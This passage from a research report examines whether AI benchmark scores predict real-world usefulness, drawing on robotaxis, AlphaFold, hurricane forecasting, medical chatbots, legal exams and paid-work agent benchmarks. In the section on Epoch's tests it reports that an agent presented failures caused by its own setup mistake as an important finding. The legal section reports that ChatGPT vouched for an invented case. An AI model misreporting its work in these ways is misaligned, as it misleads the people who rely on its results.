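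Both comparisons also leave out freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The regulator said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo filed the two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, though another report gave 3,871. Waymo said the problem with closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries, in which case even a complete count of crashes would have missed it.

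Similar concerns have arisen on city streets. The same month, federal regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have held a contest every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to test how well computers can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have found or will soon find, but have not published, so entrants can't look up the answers or train on them. Independent assessors judge the predictions.

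The main score is an average of four percentages:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

The score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. A prediction with 78% of amino acids within 1 ångström, 92% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 92. At the fourteenth contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

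The score measured how accurately a program predicted where the parts of a protein are, which is what biologists wanted to know. Andrei Lupas and colleagues in Germany had spent about ten years trying to interpret their X-ray data on one of the contest's proteins, and AlphaFold's prediction let them finish before the contest results were public. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a free database of predictions. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all of those known. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

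AlphaFold also had excellent data. Laboratories had been depositing protein structures in a public archive for about 50 years, and by the contest it held roughly 170,000. The program gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, so biologists can see which parts to check in the laboratory.

The contest AlphaFold won dealt mainly with single, still shapes, whereas proteins move and bind to other molecules. Knowing a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a drug, so the score of 92.4 is weak evidence of how many new medicines will follow. DeepMind gained prestige and a head start in drug research, which its sister company Isomorphic Labs now pursues. But DeepMind gave the predictions away, so it had no sales to lose if biologists found mistakes.

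### Hurricane forecasts

Every hurricane is a new test for forecasters. They publish predictions of where the storm's centre will be and how strong its winds will be, and within days everyone can see how far off they were. As with CASP, no one can train on the answers, because they don't exist yet at the time of the prediction.

Google DeepMind's weather model was the best of 11 models in the 2025 hurricane season and also beat the official forecast, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025). Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares the 2026 forecasts up to September 6 in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's predictions of storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's, but its predictions of wind strength only matched the center's.

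*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes a paper DeepMind published in August 2026, which found that its model's three-day hurricane forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The extra day of warning is valuable to anyone planning an evacuation. When Hurricane Isaias struck Florida that October, conventional models had first predicted it would hit southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). One storm is weak evidence, but this forecast is consistent with the results for the whole season.

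New forecasting models usually need years of refinement, but the center started using AI models in June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's to some of the model blends its forecasters consult. It could move quickly partly because it already had a routine for comparing models and combining the good ones, which a hospital that bought Watson for Oncology lacked.

Even here, the usual score, average error, doesn't measure how steady a forecast is. Officials who order evacuations need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts jumped around at first. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, so part of DeepMind's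 lead reflects the center's different goal. The center's forecasters also use live data from aircraft and satellites to judge a storm's current structure, which its operations chief, Dan Brown, says an algorithm doesn't do.

A model that scores well on one measure may not do well on a closely related one. The European forecasting center's AI model predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its predictions of their strength were worse than assuming the historical average. In August 2026, its developers released a correction that cut this error by two-thirds when applied to the 2025 storms. They could find and fix the fault within a year because they had a measured wind speed for every storm to compare with the forecast.

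### What separates the successes from the disappointments

| Case | What the contest scored | What the product had to do | Time until use | What the maker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess games | No comparable product | Never | Publicity for IBM's computers |
| Netflix Prize | Error in predicted ratings | Suggest films that members would watch and enjoy | A few years at most for two algorithms, never for the full winning entry | More satisfied subscribers |
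| Zillow | Error in estimated sale prices | Buy homes and resell them at a profit | In use from 2018, closed in 2021 | Fast growth in a new business |
| Urban Challenge | Hours of driving in a mock town | Drive passengers safely through real cities | 13 years | A new taxi market |
| AlphaFold | Positions of amino acids | Give biologists those positions | Less than a year | Prestige and a start in drug research |
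| Hurricane model | Error in path and wind strength | Help forecasters predict both | Within its first season | Prestige and a better weather model |

Task mismatch best separates the winners that became working products from those that didn't. AlphaFold and the hurricane model were used for almost exactly the tasks their tests had scored, while Netflix and Zillow needed something their contests had left out. The Urban Challenge falls in between because it tested the right task under much easier conditions, and its result carried over after a long delay. Watson also fits this pattern, since finding an answer to a quiz clue is very different from choosing a cancer treatment.

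A lack of data explains these disappointments less well, since Netflix had billions of ratings and Zillow had records of home sales across the country. Zillow arguably lacked the data that mattered, on which owners would accept which offers. But those data were irrelevant to the contest, so this explanation is hard to distinguish from task mismatch.

The makers' incentives don't distinguish the groups either, because all of them wanted publicity or growth. They differed in how soon someone could prove them wrong. A bad hurricane forecast is obvious within days, and Zillow's mistakes appeared in its accounts within months, but IBM could sell a cancer adviser for years without anyone measuring whether patients did better. Incentives may therefore affect how long a disappointing product lasts more than whether it disappoints.

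Six cases can't support much more than that. Without the robotaxis, which belong to neither group, five cases remain, and two of them are successes. An irrelevant trait shared by two of the five would have a one in ten chance of matching the successes exactly. With three explanations to try, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly by luck could be as high as 30%. Google DeepMind also made both of the successful systems, and its skill and money would explain the pattern equally well.

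Knowing that a product failed also makes it easy to find a mismatch between the contest and the product. If Zillow had made a fortune, we might now say that estimating a home's price is nearly the same task as buying it well. A fairer test would have people rate the match for many products, including obscure ones, before anyone knows the outcomes. The Leeds abdominal pain program would count against a simple version of the theory, because it disappointed elsewhere despite a realistic test.

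## Do language models that pass professional exams help people in practice?

Medicine and law both admit people to practice partly through written exams. These exams gave developers of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, well-known benchmarks. In March 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had beaten the passing mark on US medical licensing questions by more than 20 percentage points. Watson, adapted to medicine, had answered only 42% of its exam questions correctly. Also in March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers.

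Models have improved since then. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2025 test of 21 models on 29 standard medical cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at the earlier step of listing the diagnoses worth considering. The researchers revealed each case in stages, so the models had much less information at that earlier step, which is where someone at home with a new symptom would be.

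### When members of the public ask

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark articles, worked with Payne and other colleagues to test whether LLMs help people without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, they asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, which could mean bleeding around the brain.

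The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
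|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when tested alone, but their users did so in fewer than 34.5%, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the users, which implies a rate of somewhat under half. Users were no better or worse than the control group at choosing the level of care. Across all the groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

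With GPT-4o, the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared was 29 percentage points lower in the conversations than in the direct test, and at least another 31 points lower in the users' final answers.

The first drop was partly due to missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user began with only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors learn to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors could reach the accepted diagnosis for 66 from the referral letter and the patient's history.

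After the conversation, users had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Both the users and the models contributed to the failures. The models gave inconsistent advice. For example, they told one person with symptoms of bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room and told another, who had written nearly the same message, to seek emergency care. They also could have asked more questions. A medical adviser for the public has to work for people who leave out details, so a model that needs a complete description is unsuitable, even if it has extensive medical knowledge. Even perfect communication would not have fixed the advice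 on where to go for care, since the models got that right only 56.3% of the time when tested without users.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

The researchers checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's score with its users' results. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users were right less than 20% of the time. The exam scores also barely correlated with the users' results, so a developer couldn't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount.

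As in Watson's exam tests, the model received facts that the question writers had already collected. The score therefore has fairly good construct validity as a measure of medical knowledge but poor validity as a measure of how well a model helps a patient.

Simulated patients can test a model in conversation, but those in Bean and colleagues' study did not match the human users. The team gave a second LLM each scenario, told it to act as the patient and let it consult the models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human users did. Their results were also much more uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

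The simulations only weakly predicted even which scenarios people would find difficult. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than another at choosing the level of care, real users did only about 10 points better, and this estimate is imprecise. There was no relationship between simulated and real performance at naming conditions. LLMs playing patients probably write more complete messages than people do and follow another LLM's advice more easily.

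The study has limits. Participants weren't ill and received £2.25 for working through someone else's symptoms, so they may have been less careful than real patients, but also calmer. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help. The data are from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would do better.

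On their website, Bean and colleagues go further than in their paper, writing that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with a web search or their own judgement. The comparison is fair for naming a condition, but the trial found no difference in deciding where to seek care, which is arguably the more important choice.

### Chatbots and emergencies

Many people already use chatbots to ask about their health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned the user's own symptoms or a medical condition. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot intended partly to advise people how urgently they should see a doctor.

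In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose among four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. It underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and overestimated it in 83 of 128 responses to harmless problems.

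The 52% error rate attracted a lot of attention, but it is less reliable than it looks because all 64 responses came from just four cases, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies that are still developing, when a patient can talk normally but is getting worse.

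ChatGPT Health's inconsistent response to suicidal thoughts is harder to explain away. When a patient described such thoughts, it displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't measure suicide risk, the banner never appeared. Overall, it appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the test itself caused some of the errors in rating urgency. Under the original prompt, the model had to answer with a single letter from A to D and could not ask questions, whereas people normally chat with these products. The researchers ran the same 60 cases through six newer general-purpose models, though not ChatGPT Health itself, and varied how the patient wrote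 and how the model had to answer.

| Patient's message | Model's answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The share of emergencies rated as less urgent than they were was three times as high with one way of presenting the same four cases as with another. Every free-text answer counted as too low had told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and the scorers had to decide which lettered option that matched. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the effect went the other way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter, while two Claude models were right every time in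 both formats.

A bad benchmark result, like a good one, can therefore fail to carry over to practice. But these experiments don't show that the chatbots are safe. Advice to "see a doctor today" may be too slow for someone struggling to breathe, and none of the tests measured what a frightened person would do after reading the answer.

Newer models still differ a lot from one another. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested models on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk responses too low, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The models' stated confidence may not help users notice such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including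 all 23 that underrated an emergency. Watson could stay silent on clues when its confidence was low, but users can't screen out errors this way when a chatbot's stated confidence is almost always high.

### A system that interviews the patient

If patients leave out important facts, one remedy is a system that asks for them. Google's AMIE interviews patients, keeping a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts to choose its next question. It also summarises what it has understood so that the patient can correct it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 patients at a Boston clinic who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each conversation, ready to stop it if the patient might come to harm, but never had to.

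AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its top three included it for 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinic staff's, but found the staff's treatment plans more practical and cheaper.

These are real patients describing their own symptoms, so the result is stronger evidence than an exam score, but it leaves much of Bean and colleagues' question unanswered. The study had no control group, and the patients all saw a doctor or nurse practitioner afterwards, so it could not test whether AMIE alone would have led them to the right care. The clinic's staff also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have made their diagnoses more like AMIE's, including the final diagnoses in the medical records that the researchers used to score it. The study excluded people who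 needed emergency care, had a mental health complaint or could only use a phone.

### Doctors with an LLM

Early results with doctors were disappointing, even though doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or only the usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez notes that GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, who also gained nothing on average from a more accurate AI, gave its predictions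 too little weight.

Later trials were more favourable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

How doctors and models work together seems to matter. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT each assessed the case independently. The system then summarised and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85% of the time if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Because the summary listed the disagreements, clinicians saw the AI's differing suggestions without having to ask for them.

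People with less knowledge may gain more from LLMs. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with an LLM chose the right leading diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, about a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the LLM users were right and nobody in the other group was. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 68 students, but the study used three well-written cases about unusual diseases, which are close to ideal conditions for an LLM.

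Greater trust also does harm when the model is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 benchmark questions, then could revise each answer after seeing one from a system called CORA, which cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with the doctors correcting 110 wrong answers but abandoning 23 right ones.

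By the published counts, CORA's answers were right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors again did worse with the system than it did alone. If they had followed it only when it was right, they would have reached 94%. Most of the shortfall came from ignoring good advice. In 171 decisions the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the doctor kept a wrong answer in 61 of them.

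Doctors were much more likely to side with CORA when they thought a citation supported its answer. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These last two groups are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a source is normally a good reason to believe an answer, and these doctors had no easy way to tell that the model had applied a genuine source to the wrong patient.

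### The clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, tested an LLM in everyday care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

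*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where half of the clinicians had been randomly given access to AI Consult, a decision support tool. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That amounts to preventing about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

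Getting clinicians to use the advice took a lot of work that no benchmark measures. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever they finished a section of the notes. Penda also reduced the number of red alerts after clinicians complained, and cut the response time to under three seconds. During the first month, clinicians still left many red alerts unresolved, so Penda's managers began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. Users of the Leeds program had also gradually stopped using it because it took too long, but nobody there could rebuild it in a few weeks.

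The error rates warrant caution because OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it, and because the raters saw only the written notes, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to improve. If a clinician asked the right question but didn't write it down, the raters would have counted an error, and this may have happened less often in the AI group. When researchers phoned patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

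A team mostly from outside Penda then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged to have occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

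The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and a survival trial of Watson would have had the same problem.

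Other results were better. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, but that comparison leaves out the cost of building and supporting the software. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports the unchanged outcomes in its first sentence, although its headline mentions only the improved decisions.

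The tool may also be more useful than the trial could show. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these visits and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6%. Unlike the earlier study, which included coaching, the trial added no incentives for using the tool.

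Individual clinicians can point to patients AI Consult helped. One, Njeri, told Michigan Public that it had prompted a check that revealed an infant's heart defect, which she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect. Such a case barely changes a 14-day average, because treating a heart defect early mainly prevents later harm. But a bad alert that delayed or misled a patient would be just as hard to see in that average, so one story can't show whether the tool helps patients overall.

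### The bar exam

In law, the headline result was itself partly wrong. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) accepts that GPT-4 passed the bar exam with 298 out of 400, but disputes the claim that it did better than about 90% of test takers. That figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. GPT-4 did better than about 68% of July's candidates. Martínez estimated that it did better than about 62% of first-time takers and 48% of those who passed. On the essays, which resemble legal work more than multiple-choice questions do, it did better than only about 15% of those who passed.

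The bar exam also does not test whether a candidate will invent a source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must check what they file. These two had stood by the cases even after the other side could not find them.

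The invented cases would not have reached court if the model had given accurate citations or the lawyers had checked them. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, whereas a patient has no comparable way to check a diagnosis. Yet the problem has spread. By November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases with invented citations in his public database, many involving people without a lawyer. The count leaves out invented citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without any trouble, so it can't show how often the tools fail.

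To reduce false answers, companies that sell legal databases built tools that search real cases and have the model write its answer from the results. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database did so 43% of the time. The questions were deliberately difficult, and some contained a false assumption, so the rates for routine research may be lower. The products have also changed since the tests in 2024.

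The remaining errors can be harder to catch than the ones in *Mata*. A lawyer who looks up the citation finds a real case and must read it to see that it does not support the claim. The dermatologists in Chanda's study faced the same difficulty and usually deferred to the AI.

AI tools did better in a later comparison. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that ChatGPT and three specialised products scored 74% to 78% on legal research questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The comparison did not include the Westlaw and Lexis tools that Magesh and colleagues had tested, and it did not measure how well lawyers do when they use the products.

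Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues came closer to testing whether language models help in practice in a 2025 randomised trial with 127 law students. Students worked faster with AI on most of six realistic tasks, and the quality of their work often improved. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview without a legal database produced more invented material than those working without AI, while students using Vincent AI, which searches real legal sources, produced about as little as those without AI.

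## Do frontier scores predict how well AI agents do paid work?

The law students in Schwarcz's trial used AI as an assistant and finished the work themselves. Developers now also sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as agents. An agent completes a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and returns the finished result. Exams are a poor measure of how well a model can do this, so researchers have started building benchmarks from work that clients have paid people to do.

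### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of them from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the written brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

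An agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers first tried scoring each project with a detailed checklist, but work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

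In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, or about 95 of the 230. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%.

Agents could do almost no freelance work in October 2025, but 13 months later that claim was badly out of date. A low score is therefore poor evidence of a lasting gap, even though it is good evidence of what agents could not do when tested. The same caution applies to the trial of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues, which used models from 2024.

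The 41.3% score does not measure the share of all freelance work that an agent can do, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The evaluators also seem to have known which work came from the AI, unlike the panel that compared Watson's treatments with doctors' choices in Bangkok. With 230 projects, chance alone could move the score by about six percentage points either way.

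An agent can be worth using long before it passes on most projects. Suppose a client gives every project to an agent first, spends an hour checking the result, and pays a professional to do the 11.5 hours of work again if the agent failed. The human time per project is then:

1 hour + (share of failures × 11.5 hours)

At a 2.5% pass rate this comes to 12.2 hours, so the client would do better without the agent. At 41.3% it comes to about 7.8 hours, which saves a third of the time. Ignoring the cost of running it, the agent starts to save time once its pass rate reaches about 9%.

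This calculation assumes that the client notices every failure. If the client wrongly accepts one failed project in ten, about one in eight of the accepted results will be faulty. That error rate may be tolerable for advertising images, but not for the drawings of a load-bearing wall.

### Two thirds of the checklist

Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results from an employee.

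The missing third often included the hardest part of the job. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect a setup mistake.

These scores also leave out some progress. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If the staff keep removing tasks that agents can do, the average score will stay low while agents take over more of the work.

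In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees, including Fable 5.2, which had passed 41.3% of the freelance projects. The most likely reason is that a freelance brief in the Remote Labor Index contains everything the worker needs, whereas Epoch's tasks require the agent to find out how the organisation does things. The freelance score is therefore a better guide for a client with a self-contained job than for an employer hoping to replace an employee.

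### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

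*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

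The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then mean a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

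This uncertainty has made forecasting difficult. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this guess much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the plausible range for the 12-hour estimate was 5 to 66 hours, and November's figure was close to the January guess, though it was measured on harder tasks.

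A 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The people it times are also new to the project, so a task that takes them 27 hours may take an experienced employee much less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it.

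METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks, but developers find it harder to train them for this work because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check immediately whether an attempt succeeded.

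### From 50% to 99% reliability

Few employers would give important work to someone who fails half the time. To estimate how long a task an agent could do with 99% reliability, we can start with a simple assumption, that failure is equally likely at every moment of the task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is then:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

For a 99% chance of success and a horizon of 27 hours:

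t = 27 hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 23 minutes

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person more than three working days would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

We can check the assumption against the horizons METR has measured at 80% reliability, the highest level it reports. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. The assumption predicts 44 minutes at 80%, which is too optimistic for this model.

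METR fits a different curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. The last column of the table applies this curve to a 27-hour horizon, using the steepness that matches GPT-5's two results. The curve may be steeper or shallower for newer models.

| Chance of success | Task length if failure is equally likely at every moment | Task length on a curve like GPT-5's |
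|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
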